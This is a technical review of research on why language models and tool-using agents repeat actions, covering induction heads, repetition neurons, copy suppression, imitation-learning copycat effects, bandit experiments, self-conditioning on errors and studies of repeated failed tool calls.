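The heads that copy text also help a model learn from examples in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues gave their 13-billion-parameter model lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. When the model had to supply the number, one head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines from the same category. This head also copied random sequences, so it met the definition of an induction head.

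A head that copies literally finds an earlier A followed by B and predicts B at the next A. This head found a token similar to A and predicted what followed that token. Such looser matching is useful to an agent, which often has to apply an earlier call's format to a new file. If one head does both kinds of copying, removing it to prevent repeated calls also makes the model worse at following examples.

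### Repetition neurons

Attention heads bring earlier text to the current position, but feed-forward neurons also affect what the model writes next. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for neurons that respond when a text starts to repeat. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models: Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and a Japanese model. They counted a text as repetitive if the same ten-token sequence appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. For each neuron, they measured how much higher its average activation was over the 30 tokens after the repetition began than over the 30 tokens before. A few neurons had much larger increases than the rest, and the activation of the top four in Gemma-2B kept rising as the repetition went on.

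Hiraoka and Inui then set these neurons to zero from the point where the repetition began, in 100 new texts per model. This reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, so most of the repetition remained. Switching off random neurons reduced it less. When they instead added 1.0 to the neurons' activations in texts that had not been repetitive, many became repetitive.Giving random neurons the same increase had a weaker effect, so some of the added repetition may come simply from disturbing the network.

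In one of their examples, Gemma-2B was writing about kitchen sinks when the researchers raised the neurons' activations in the middle of a sentence. The model finished the sentence and then copied sentences it had written before the intervention, so the neurons had apparently made it more likely to copy its earlier text.

Induction heads may find the earlier text and drive the repetition neurons, but the layers where the two appear are weak evidence for or against this. A head can influence a neuron many layers later, and two components in the same layer may be unrelated. In Gemma-2B, induction heads and repetition neurons were both concentrated around the same two depths, although induction heads were most common in layer 14 of 18 and repetition neurons in the last layer. Pythia and LLaMA showed no strong alignment between the two. In all three models, some peaks in the distribution of repetition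 neurons across layers coincided with "self-finding" heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token instead of the token after them.

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, tested both components by removing them, mainly from Llama-3.1-8B. That model has 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons. It saw ten labelled examples, then had to label a new item. In one task, "XHXH" had a pattern and "ZEWF" did not. The researchers measured recall, the share of patterned items that the model labelled correctly.

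Removing the 31 attention heads (3%) with the strongest induction behaviour lowered recall by 53 to 77 percentage points across five tasks. Switching off 250 repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers lowered it by 38 to 68 points. Doing both lowered recall by more than 90% in three of the five tasks. But removing the heads also improved the model's labelling of items without a pattern by 3 to 38 points, so part of the loss in recall may be a shift from one label to the other.

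Doan and colleagues interpret the results as a cascade, in which the heads detect a repeated structure and then activate the neurons. The combined ablation doesn't establish this order. In a simple chain, completely disabling either the heads or the neurons would do as much damage as disabling both. Ablating both did more damage, so either each ablation left part of the chain working or the heads and neurons also contribute separately.

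Switching off 250 neurons in the middle of the network reduced repetition in texts the model wrote itself, while lowering recall by only 1.5 to 7 points. It also lowered BLEU, a score for similarity to a human translation, by less than one point in translation into English. Switching off late neurons reduced repetition by up to 40% but lowered BLEU by 3.6 to 12 points. Removing the top 3% of induction heads also sharply reduced repetition, but removing more heads brought some of it back, and removing random heads had some effect too. These results suggest that copying relies on many parts of the network, some of which can be removed with less damage than others. The repetitive texts were ordinary prose, and Doan and colleagues did not test whether a model with its middle neurons switched off can still repeat a tool call correctly when a task requires it.

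### Two kinds of repetition

The same repetitive output can arise from different processes inside a model. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) had three Pythia models (70 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters) continue the first 50 characters of human-written sentences under greedy decoding. The 1.4-billion model fell into a repeating cycle on 82.5% of them. When the researchers gave the model only two copies of the repeated text, without what had come before it, the model continued the cycle every time. This produced two sets of outputs with the same words, one where the repetition arose spontaneously and one where copies in the context prompted it.

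The model was confident from the start of a spontaneous cycle. When copies prompted the repetition, its confidence started low and rose steeply around the second cycle. Some of this difference comes from the experiment's design, because greedy decoding had already picked the tokens in a spontaneous cycle as the most probable, while the first copy in the other condition appears without the text that led to it.

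Mahaut and Franzon trained a simple conversion from each head's output to token scores to see whether the head favoured the token that continued the cycle or the most likely alternative. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, one head in layer 4 and one in layer 9 favoured continuing in both spontaneous and prompted repetition. In spontaneous repetition, their effect did not peak until the second cycle, once the context contained enough repeated text to copy. One head in layer 8 favoured continuing only in spontaneous repetition, and one in layer 10 only in prompted repetition. Most heads contributed a little to spontaneous repetition, whereas prompted repetition depended on a few heads, while others favoured the alternative more strongly with each cycle.

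Under nucleus sampling, the wording of a spontaneous repetition also changed more than that of a prompted one. With several cycles already in the prompt, the prompted repetition continued in nearly the same words even when the model sampled from a wide range of tokens.

Mahaut and Franzon did not remove any heads, so their results show which heads are associated with each kind of repetition but don't establish causation. The contrast also depends on the model. In the smallest Pythia, the same two heads were associated with repetition in both conditions. The results for the largest are less certain because the researchers ran it at reduced numerical precision.

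An agent might show both kinds of repetition in turn. It could first repeat a call without copying, because the same situation leads the model to the same choice. Once the history contains two or more identical calls, copying heads could help sustain the loop. This would fit the account of Pipis and colleagues, in which self-reinforcement strengthens a loop that began for another reason. If this is right, deleting old calls might end a loop without preventing the model from starting it again.

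### Induction head toxicity

In *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that induction heads cause runaway repetition by crowding out the other heads. They asked five models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, to repeat a token between 2 and 512 times. The larger the requested number, the more the models overshot it.

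The researchers identified the heads with activation patching. They ran a model on a sequence it could complete by copying, and on a corrupted version in which a random token replaced the one to copy. They then reran the corrupted version, replacing one head's output with its output from the intact sequence. The importance of a head is

I = (patched score − corrupted score) / (intact score − corrupted score)

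where each score is that of the correct token. A head that restores the whole difference has an importance of 1, and a head that restores none has 0. Wang and colleagues took the top 2% as induction heads and defined toxicity as a state in which these heads account for at least 65% of the total importance of all heads, ignoring signs. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their share rose sharply during the repetition task and stayed lower on ordinary test questions.

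The researchers chose these heads for their role in copying, so we would expect their share to be high when the model is copying. A high share doesn't show that these heads suppress the others. The user had also asked for repetition, so what needs explaining is why the model failed to stop. This is a different problem from why an agent repeats a call that nobody requested.

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called descaling, which divides each induction head's output by log(t + 2), where t is the number of tokens generated so far. With natural logarithms, this reduces the heads' output to about 40% of normal after 10 tokens and 16% after 512. They write that the model then repeats accurately up to 512 times, but their table shows an average of 118.9 repetitions when the target was 512. Dividing by t instead gave 186.7, closer to the target, though they call the logarithm the best option.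 Descaling may have stopped the runaway repetition, but by these figures it didn't control how many times the model repeated. They appear to have since withdrawn the paper, and its theory needs independent support before anyone relies on it.

The method's formula also weakens the heads as the output gets longer, whether or not the text is repetitive. An agent that wrote a long passage of reasoning before a tool call would therefore be less able to copy a file path correctly, even if it had never repeated itself.

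### Heads that work against copying

Transformers also contain components that oppose copying. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, analysed one such component, attention head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", repeating a word from the context. In response, the head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more probable.

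The researchers found evidence for this account in the head's parameters. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. They also removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's predictions remained on ordinary web text. Removing the head's effect made the model's predictions worse on average, so suppression is useful and corrects excessive copying.

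Copy suppression also makes ablation results harder to interpret. If researchers remove a head that copies, the suppressing head has less to suppress, so the change in the output understates how much copying the removed head did. McDougall and colleagues observed this with sentences that mention John and Mary and stop just before the name of the person Mary gives something to, which should be "John". When they removed the three main heads that copy the name, later parts of the network made up for some of the loss. Two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of this compensation.

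Copy suppression would explain why the heads that pushed against prompted repetition in Pythia did so more strongly with each cycle, since a more confident copied prediction gives such a head more to suppress. Mahaut and Franzon did not test this explanation. The cycles continued despite these heads, so their effect was too weak to stop the repetition. An agent's repeated call may similarly depend on the balance between copying and suppression. That would fit Chen and colleagues' finding that, at points where their agent had looped, the repeated call and the call that later broke the pattern were on average almost equally probable.

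### From short repeats to an agent's history

Most of these experiments used short or artificial repeats, such as sequences of random tokens, one token repeated hundreds of times, or a phrase that recurs within 100 tokens. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) used short English sentences, which are somewhat closer to normal language. It reports that induction heads in Llama-2-7B attended to an earlier mention of a repeated item and were sensitive to the order of the items. But this experiment measured attention without changing it, and even these sentences differ greatly from an agent's history, in which thousands of tokens of observations can separate two calls.

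No published study appears to have causally traced an agent's repeated action to particular heads or neurons. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small agents that repeat failed calls, but it relies on the probabilities of their outputs. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) uses patching on tool calls, replacing the output of single heads and measuring the change in the score of the token that opens a call. It studies whether a model calls a tool at all, not whether it copies an earlier call.

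The same method could test whether induction heads cause the repetition. A researcher could stop an agent just before a known loop, remove its induction heads, and compare the probability of the repeated call with that of a sensible alternative. Both calls need the same format, so comparing them would partly correct for the general damage from removal. Removing the same number of random heads would provide a baseline. Copying is unlikely to explain all the repetition, since Chen and colleagues' agent usually chose the action it later repeated before that action had appeared in the history.

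## Do agents imitate their own most frequent actions and errors?

Robotics researchers ran into the copying problem before language-model agents were common. In imitation learning, a network learns from recordings of an expert to predict the expert's next action, then acts on its own predictions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) showed that such a network can learn to repeat its last action instead of responding to its surroundings.

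Their example is a car at a red light. The expert brakes at every step until the light turns green, then presses the throttle at every step. A network that always predicts the previous action is wrong only once, when the light changes. Over a recording of 100 steps, it would be right about 99% of the time, but a car driven this way would never start moving.

Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem and expect it when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the network can work out the previous action from its input. For a language-model agent, the first condition holds in tasks where a competent person would also do much the same thing many times, such as reading through a long file. The second usually holds, because the agent's context contains its earlier actions word for word.

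### Robots that copy their last movement

The researchers tested the idea on six simulated robots. Each imitator network received the positions of the robot's joints at two successive moments, from which it could infer the previous action. To measure repetition, the researchers trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. The imitators' actions were easier to predict than the expert's in all six tasks. The prediction error for imitators was about a third of that for the expert on HalfCheetah, a running robot, and less than a thirtieth on a humanoid. Imitators with more predictable actions tended to earn less reward, and some HalfCheetahs never started moving.

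Earlier studies had found that networks with a longer history predicted new recordings of the expert better but controlled the machine worse, so overfitting doesn't explain the worse control. As a remedy, Wen and colleagues trained each network to form an internal state from which a rival network could not recover the previous action. For a one-legged hopping robot, this raised the reward from 293 to 683, although the error in predicting the expert's next action grew about tenfold.

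The rival network also received the expert's next action, so the training removed only the information about the previous action that it didn't share with the next one. A cruder version that tried to remove all information about the previous action did clearly worse in four of the six tasks. Networks that saw only one moment also did worse in most tasks than networks that saw two. The history was therefore useful even though it made copying possible, which is a reason to be careful about deleting an agent's history.

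These were small control networks, so we can't infer from the figures how often a language model copies. But the experiments show that training a network to predict an expert can be enough to make it repeat itself.

### When a model takes its own actions as evidence

An imitator can make mistakes even if it predicts the expert perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why with a game in which one box contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that the opened box contains the prize.

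Now the model has to play without being told where the prize is. It picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that this box contains the prize, as it would have done with the other box. Its random choice is no evidence of where the prize is, but the model treats it like the choice of the expert, who knew. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

The same error can make a model repeat itself. Ortega and colleagues use a multi-armed bandit, a game in which the player repeatedly chooses one of several arms, each with an unknown chance of paying out. In their version, the best of five arms pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best but is a little careless, pulling it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

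Call the best arm θ, the chosen arm a and the result o. Someone watching the expert should update with Bayes' rule:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor is the evidence in the expert's choice. If the model itself chose a without knowing θ, that factor should go:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) marks an action that the model set itself. The model can still learn from the action's result, but no longer from having chosen it.

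Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and gets no reward. A pull of arm 3 gives no reward 25% of the time if arm 3 is the best arm and 75% of the time if another arm is best, so this result cuts the odds that arm 3 is best to a third. But the expert would choose arm 3 with 60% probability if it were best and 10% otherwise, so a model that counts its own pull as evidence also multiplies the odds by six. Together, the two updates double the odds that arm 3 is best, even though the pull failed. The table continues the calculation for a model that keeps pulling arm 3 and never gets a reward.

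| Unpaid pulls of arm 3 | Own pulls counted as evidence: belief that arm 3 is best | Chance of pulling it next | Own pulls not counted: belief that arm 3 is best | Chance of pulling it next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 27% | 8% | 14% |
| 3 | 67% | 43% | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 89% | 54% | 0.1% | 10% |

Ortega and colleagues simulated three games of 20 pulls for each kind of model. Of the three models that counted their own pulls as evidence, two settled on a wrong arm. One of them pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, though it received only five rewards in the whole game. All three models that didn't count their own pulls as evidence moved towards the best arm. Six games are too few to measure how often this happens, but the table shows why they turned out this way.

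The delusion shrinks when observations are informative. If the best arm paid 95% of the time and the others 5%, an empty result would be 19 times as likely from a wrong arm. That would outweigh the factor of six from the pull, and the belief in arm 3 would fall from 20% to about 7% after one failure. An error message that clearly rules out a call should therefore protect an agent from this kind of repetition better than an ambiguous result, such as an empty list of search results.

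Language models learn from text whose writers knew things they did not write down. For example, a developer who runs the same command twice usually has a reason, even if the transcript doesn't show it. A model trained on such transcripts could learn to continue as though there were a good reason for the repetition, and it may do the same after repeating a command itself. This is plausible, but Ortega and colleagues did not test a language model.

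Their remedy is to put the model's own actions in the context during training and have an expert who knows θ supply the action the model should have predicted. The model then learns that its own past actions aren't evidence about θ. Recorded transcripts alone can't provide this training, because they don't show what the expert would do after the model acts differently. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the rewards its own actions earn, also puts those actions in the context, so one would expect it to weaken the effect.

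### Frequency bias

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked for copying in language models that played bandit games. They tested Google's open Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In the main game, the model chose among ten buttons named after colours. Each button had an average reward between 0 and 1, but random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made single rewards unreliable. The prompt listed every earlier step with its action and reward, for instance `Step=4 Action=green Reward=0.24`.

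To test for copying, the researchers wrote the history themselves. They started with 2 to 10 button presses from a random policy, then repeated the last press up to 100 times and measured the probability the model gave each of the ten buttons. They did this for five different repeated buttons with five starting histories each, which took 25,000 passes through each model.

They sorted the model's choices into three groups. A choice was greedy if the button had the best reward of those tried so far, frequent if it was the most common button in the history, and "other" if it was neither. When the most common button also had the best reward, they counted the choice as greedy, so a frequent choice always meant passing over a button with a better record.

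The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, and its certainty in that choice rose with the number of repetitions. Schmied and colleagues call this frequency bias. The 27-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button only 14% of the time, and its certainty fell as the repetitions increased. So more copies of an action in the context don't make every model more likely to repeat it, at least when each copy comes with a reward that can be compared with others.

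The repeated button in the experiment was always both the most common and the last one pressed, so the small model may have been copying the most recent action, as Wen and colleagues' robots did. A history with 50 presses of blue followed by two of red would separate the two explanations. The researchers also scored the buttons directly, so the model apparently wrote no reasoning before choosing, whereas many agents do.

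### Greed without copying

The 27-billion-parameter model still repeated itself, but because it was greedy, meaning it favored the action with the best average reward so far. In a hypothetical history, an agent has pressed blue 50 times for an average reward of 0.2, has pressed red once for 0.9, and has never pressed green. A model that copies its most frequent action will press blue, a greedy model will press red, and a model that explores might press green, which could be better than both.

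Once a greedy model has pressed red for a while, its transcript looks just like that of a model that copies its own earlier actions. If red then starts giving low rewards, its average falls and the greedy model switches to something else, while the copying model keeps pressing red.

Schmied and colleagues measured greed by the share of buttons that a model tried at least once in 50 steps. With ten buttons and written reasoning, the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40% of them and the two larger models tried 65%. Without reasoning, every model tried only about 25%. The share stopped rising after roughly ten steps. These games are noisy enough that a few lucky presses can make a poor button look like the best, and a greedy model may then never find a better one.

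Greed and copying need different remedies. When the researchers made the models try every button once at the start, the 27-billion-parameter model performed nearly as well as the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), a standard strategy that the researchers treat as optimal. The model could therefore use a full record of rewards well, but it didn't collect one on its own. Deleting its history would have removed the record it needed. If it had instead been copying its earlier actions, deleting repeated presses from its history might have helped.

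Better reasoning did not reliably lead to better choices either. UCB scores each button by its average reward plus a bonus that shrinks the more the button is pressed, so untried buttons always come first. When asked to follow UCB, the 27-billion-parameter model identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. But even when it calculated correctly, it chose the greedy button 58% of the time and the correct one only 21%. In one example, it calculated that the untried buttons had an infinite score, wrote that it would explore them later, and pressed green, which it had already pressed seven times.

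Repeating an action makes more sense in a bandit task than in most agent tasks. Once a player has found the best button, the right strategy is to keep pressing it, and each press gives a new random reward. A repeated file search usually returns the same result. The bandit results show how a model chooses between familiar and unfamiliar actions, but they don't measure how often tool-using agents get stuck in loops.

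### What reinforcement learning changed

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning, rewarding the reasoning and actions that earned more in the game. They reported the effect on frequency bias for the smaller model. When the history contained up to ten repetitions, its share of frequent choices fell from 70% to 35%, while choices that were neither frequent nor greedy rose from 8% to 35%. The share of frequent choices stayed high when the history contained many repetitions and so most resembled a long loop.

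The trained model also tried a larger share of the buttons, by about 12 percentage points. An extra reward for pressing an untried button raised that share further, from 50% to 70%.

Schmied and colleagues suggest that frequency bias comes from supervised pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text that others wrote. This would fit the copycat problem. But they also trained the 2-billion-parameter model on recordings of UCB, which is imitation learning too, and the model then played about as well as UCB. Ortega and colleagues' argument can explain why this worked. UCB bases its choices only on past presses and rewards, which the model can also see, so UCB's choices don't reveal any hidden knowledge. Imitation should be riskier when the expert knows something the model can't see.

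Reinforcement learning does not always make a model less repetitive. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on five-armed bandits, using either recorded runs of the UCB algorithm or reinforcement learning. Both methods raised average results to about UCB's level. But the trained models were greedier than the untrained ones and more likely to abandon the best arm early and never return to it. Some learned to imitate UCB with a shortcut, dropping an arm for good after a few poor rewards.

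The prompts gave only the number of pulls and the average reward for each arm, so the models had no sequence of past actions to copy. Greedy action selection alone can therefore make a model repeat an action, and replacing the raw history with statistics won't prevent this.

The two studies' results are compatible if reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to follow rewards. Training would then make a model that used to copy the most frequent action less repetitive, but it may make a model that already followed rewards more repetitive. The training games in both studies lasted only 50 steps, and settling early on a decent arm often works well in games that short. All these models are small by current standards, and Schmied and colleagues call for tests on frontier models. The fall from 96% to 14% between two sizes of Gemma 2 suggests that a large current model may not have the same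 bias.

### Do models copy their own error rate?

A model can also imitate the quality of its earlier work. Sinha, Arun and colleagues studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), using a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the user gives a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and reports the result. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the correct answers are 88, 57 and −7.

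Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of the open models in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Small error rates do add up over a long task. If a model is right with a constant probability p at each turn, the number of turns before its chance of a perfect run falls to one half is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

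which gives about 69 turns at p = 0.99. But the probability was not constant. The accuracy of individual turns fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so a single early slip could not have caused the decline.

As a task proceeds, the context gets longer and collects more of the model's mistakes. To separate the effects of length and mistakes on accuracy, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a completely correct history, many models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, which points to the length of the context. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The number of turns was the same each time, so length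 can't explain this second decline, which they call self-conditioning.

Larger models were more accurate than smaller ones over long histories, but not over histories containing errors. Three open models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell as the researchers added more errors to it. Sinha and colleagues conclude in the text that scale does not reduce self-conditioning, but claim in a caption that scale increases it. By contrast, frequency bias in Gemma 2 nearly disappeared in the largest version.

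Thinking removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before every answer had stable accuracy at turn 100, even when every answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The training may have taught the models to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. The set-up also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models began their reasoning afresh each turn, and it did not refer back to their earlier answers. The second reason would not apply to a harness that keeps old reasoning in the context.

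Gemma 3 models, which are not thinking models, still made more errors when the history contained more errors, even with written step-by-step reasoning in every turn. Telling models to check their previous total helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks filled the context, and accuracy then collapsed sooner than it did without them. The checks made almost no difference to the Qwen3 thinking models.

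The last remedy was a sliding window that showed the model only its most recent turns. In a test on Gemma 3 12B, accuracy improved as the window got smaller. This task suits a window unusually well, because the only past information the model needs is the last total. A coding agent would be worse off without a record of which files it had read. A smaller window also shortens the context, so the result alone doesn't show that removing the errors improved accuracy.

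### Copying an error rate and copying an action

In self-conditioning, a model makes more mistakes after reading its own mistakes, but it doesn't need to repeat any particular action or text. In the running-sum task, the correct answer changes at almost every turn, and so do the wrong ones, so the additional mistakes aren't the same number written again.

Bayes' rule shows how this could happen even if the model copies no text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has learned from careful writers, who make errors in 1% of their answers, and careless ones, who make errors in 30%. Before the first answer, the odds are 100 to 1 that the writer is careful. Three of the model's first ten answers then contain errors. That is (0.3/0.01)³ × (0.7/0.99)⁷, or about 2,400, times as likely with a careless writer, so the odds are now about 24 to 1 that the writer is careless. The model should therefore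 expect an error in the next answer with a probability of about 29%. This mistake has the same form as a self-delusion, because the model treats its own output as evidence about who is writing.

Copying old actions and conditioning on old errors call for different changes to the history. Rewording old actions would make them harder to copy exactly, but would leave the mistakes in place. Correcting old answers would remove the evidence that the agent is careless, but would leave just as much text to copy. An agent that doesn't condition on its errors can still repeat its actions. Gemini 2.5, for example, is a thinking model, and it tended to repeat old actions when playing Pokémon.

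Sinha and colleagues also saw models imitate the form of their own output when the history contained no planted errors. When the researchers removed the written reasoning from earlier turns, leaving only the answers, ordinary models soon stopped reasoning altogether, although the instructions still asked for it. This resembles an agent falling into a fixed pattern of calls more closely than the planted errors do.

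In a real agent the two effects can be hard to tell apart, because a useless repeat is itself an error. The researchers read annotated records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that about 20% of the failures in GAIA (questions that need web searches and other tools), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates depend on the researchers' judgement, and no one tested whether the agents would have done better with altered histories. An agent may also repeat a mistake because the task is too hard for it, or because a call that just failed still seems like the best option.

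The controlled evidence is stronger, but it comes from an artificial task and models released by 2025. It applies least to agents that reason before each action, because reasoning removed the effect in the one model family tested with it.

### The echo trap

Training can make an agent repetitive before it has any history to copy. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train agents on four tasks, including a bandit task, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses a slippery grid. The agents improved at first, but many training runs on the simpler tasks later collapsed. In the bandit task, the agents' reasoning about the reward each arm might give was varied at first, but they ended up writing nearly the same text every time. The researchers call this the echo trap.

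Their explanation is that the model learns from its own attempts. If one line of reasoning happens to earn a reward, training makes it more likely, so it appears in more of the next attempts and is reinforced again. This loop changes the model's parameters from one round of training to the next, whereas repeated text in a context reinforces itself without changing them.

One of their training methods, GRPO, shows why this is hard to escape. The agent makes 16 attempts from the same starting situation, and the training signal for attempt i is

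Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

A positive value makes the text of that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If all 16 attempts follow the same pattern and earn the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero, so the rewards no longer move the agent towards new behaviour.

Rewards often became less varied well before the collapse. In one run on Frozen Lake with PPO, another training method, the standard deviation of the rewards dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. The researchers therefore tried training only on the starting situations with the most varied results. On Frozen Lake, keeping the most varied 75% delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it. The benefit was smaller with GRPO.

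The trap did not appear in the fourth task, WebShop, where training succeeded with both methods, perhaps because the model was already fairly good at shopping when it started. These training runs used small Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion parameters for WebShop and 0.5 billion for the other tasks, so they don't show whether the trap persists in the much larger models behind current agents.

The bandit task had only one turn, so the agents' repetitive reasoning can't have come from earlier actions in their context. Pruning or summarizing the history would not reduce this repetition, which comes from the model's parameters.

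## Why does an agent repeat a call it has just seen fail?

When a tool call fails, the harness normally leaves the call in the history and adds the error message after it. The message gives the model an explicit reason not to repeat the call, but the exact text of the call is also in the context, and text in a context tends to make its own repetition more likely. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Esmail Gumaan found that the text of the call nearly always had the stronger influence in small models.

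### Corrective gain

Gumaan compares the probability of a call before and after it fails. Let C be the context before the attempt, a the call that will fail there, and o the observation that follows. The corrective gain is

G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C + a + o)

where the plus sign again means "append". A positive gain means that the record of the failure made the call less likely, as intended. A negative gain means that it made the call more likely.

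To separate the effect of the call's text from the effect of the error message, Gumaan also pairs the same call with a neutral observation, "Call recorded.", which doesn't reveal whether the call worked. This gives two terms:

copying term = log P(a | C + a + neutral) − log P(a | C)

meaning term = log P(a | C + a + error) − log P(a | C + a + neutral)

The copying term is the effect of having the call in the context. The meaning term is the additional effect of the report that the call failed, and it should be negative if the model takes the error into account. Their sum is −G. With a third observation that falsely reports success, we can compare contexts that differ only in the reported result.

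In one test item, the agent has to look up a contact. The correct call is `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')`, but the history contains the failed call `find_contact(contact_name='Dana Bergmann')`, which has the wrong argument name. The log-probabilities below are invented, but their differences match the averages for Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the tested models.

| Context | Log-probability of the failed call |
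|---|---|
| Before the attempt | −20.0 |
| After the call and the neutral observation | −10.1 |
| After the call and a report of success | −9.0 |
| After the call and its error message | −6.1 |

The copying term is −10.1 − (−20.0) = 9.9 nats, and the meaning term is −6.1 − (−10.1) = 4.0 nats, so the corrective gain is −13.9 nats. The model is more likely to repeat the call after reading that it failed than after reading that it succeeded. The probability of repeating the call has risen by a factor of about a million, but only from two in a billion to about 1 in 450, so a large negative gain doesn't necessarily mean that the agent will repeat the call.

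### Six small models

Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters: three sizes of SmolLM2 and one model each from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. A simulated office gave them twelve tools for files, contacts, messages and a calendar. He made the failing calls himself, so every model received the same kinds of mistake. To make them, he altered correct calls, for example by leaving out a required argument, misspelling a tool's name or writing a date in the wrong format.

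The gain was negative in all six models, on at least 90% of the items in each. It averaged −17.4 nats per call, or about −1 nat per token. The copying term accounted for 83% of the effect. The meaning term was small but had the wrong sign in every model, perhaps because an error message contains the tool name and the argument again. Compared with a false report of success, the error message made a repeat clearly more likely in three models and clearly less likely in only one.

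The correct call shares most of its tokens with the failed one, so it also became more likely, by 4.3 nats on average. But the failed call gained much more, which moved the difference between them 13.1 nats in its favour.

Gumaan also calculated how the model would choose if its only options were the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. The probability of choosing the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. A stricter test, which lets the model write anything, is whether greedy decoding reproduces the failed call word for word. It never did before the attempt, but afterwards it did on 19% of items on average.

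That average comes almost entirely from the SmolLM2 models, which repeated the call on 43%, 41% and 27% of items, from the smallest model to the largest. Qwen2.5-0.5B repeated it on 3%, and the Qwen3 and Llama models never did. All six models became more likely to write the failed call, but only the SmolLM2 models changed enough to write it often.

In a second test, three of the models had to repair short Python programs after reading the interpreter's real output. The gain was again close to −1 nat per token. The meaning term was slightly negative here, so the error output discouraged the models from repeating the faulty program, but the copying term was typically about 60 times as large.

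The planted mistakes make the effect look larger than it would be for an agent's own mistakes. The models would hardly ever have written these calls themselves, so the calls' probabilities had a lot of room to rise. The largest effects, 30 to 52 nats, came from attempts to write to a protected file, which the task gave the agent no reason to touch. If an agent chose a call that had a probability of 50%, the call's log-probability can rise by at most 0.7 nats, because no probability can exceed 100%. The figure of 17 nats therefore shows how strongly these models copy, but it is little guide to how much more often an agent will repeat its own mistake.

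### Rewriting the record of the failure

Gumaan then varied how the context recorded the failure, in tests on SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. The table gives the average change in the log-probability of repeating the call, compared with the standard record on the same items.

| Change to the record | Change in nats |
|---|---|
| Shorter error message | −0.28 |
| Longer error message with a hint | −0.20 |
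| Added instruction not to repeat failed calls | +0.07 |
| Failure placed before the earlier, successful steps | −0.88 |
| The same call fails twice | +3.33 |
| The same call fails three times | +4.03 |
| A different wrong call fails instead | −13.71 |
| A description of the failure replaces the call | −16.37 |
| Only the note "attempt 1 failed" replaces the call | −18.62 |

The first three changes had no clear effect, even though the longer message named the argument the model should have used. Moving the failure further back helped only a little, so recency explains little of the effect. A second failure made a repeat considerably more likely, and a third added only another 0.7 nats. Sentence repetition in ordinary prose rises and levels off in a similar way.

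Most of the added probability disappeared when the call that failed was different from the call being scored, so the effect is mostly specific to the text of the failed call. The test probably understates this specificity, because both wrong calls were variants of the same correct call and shared most of their tokens.

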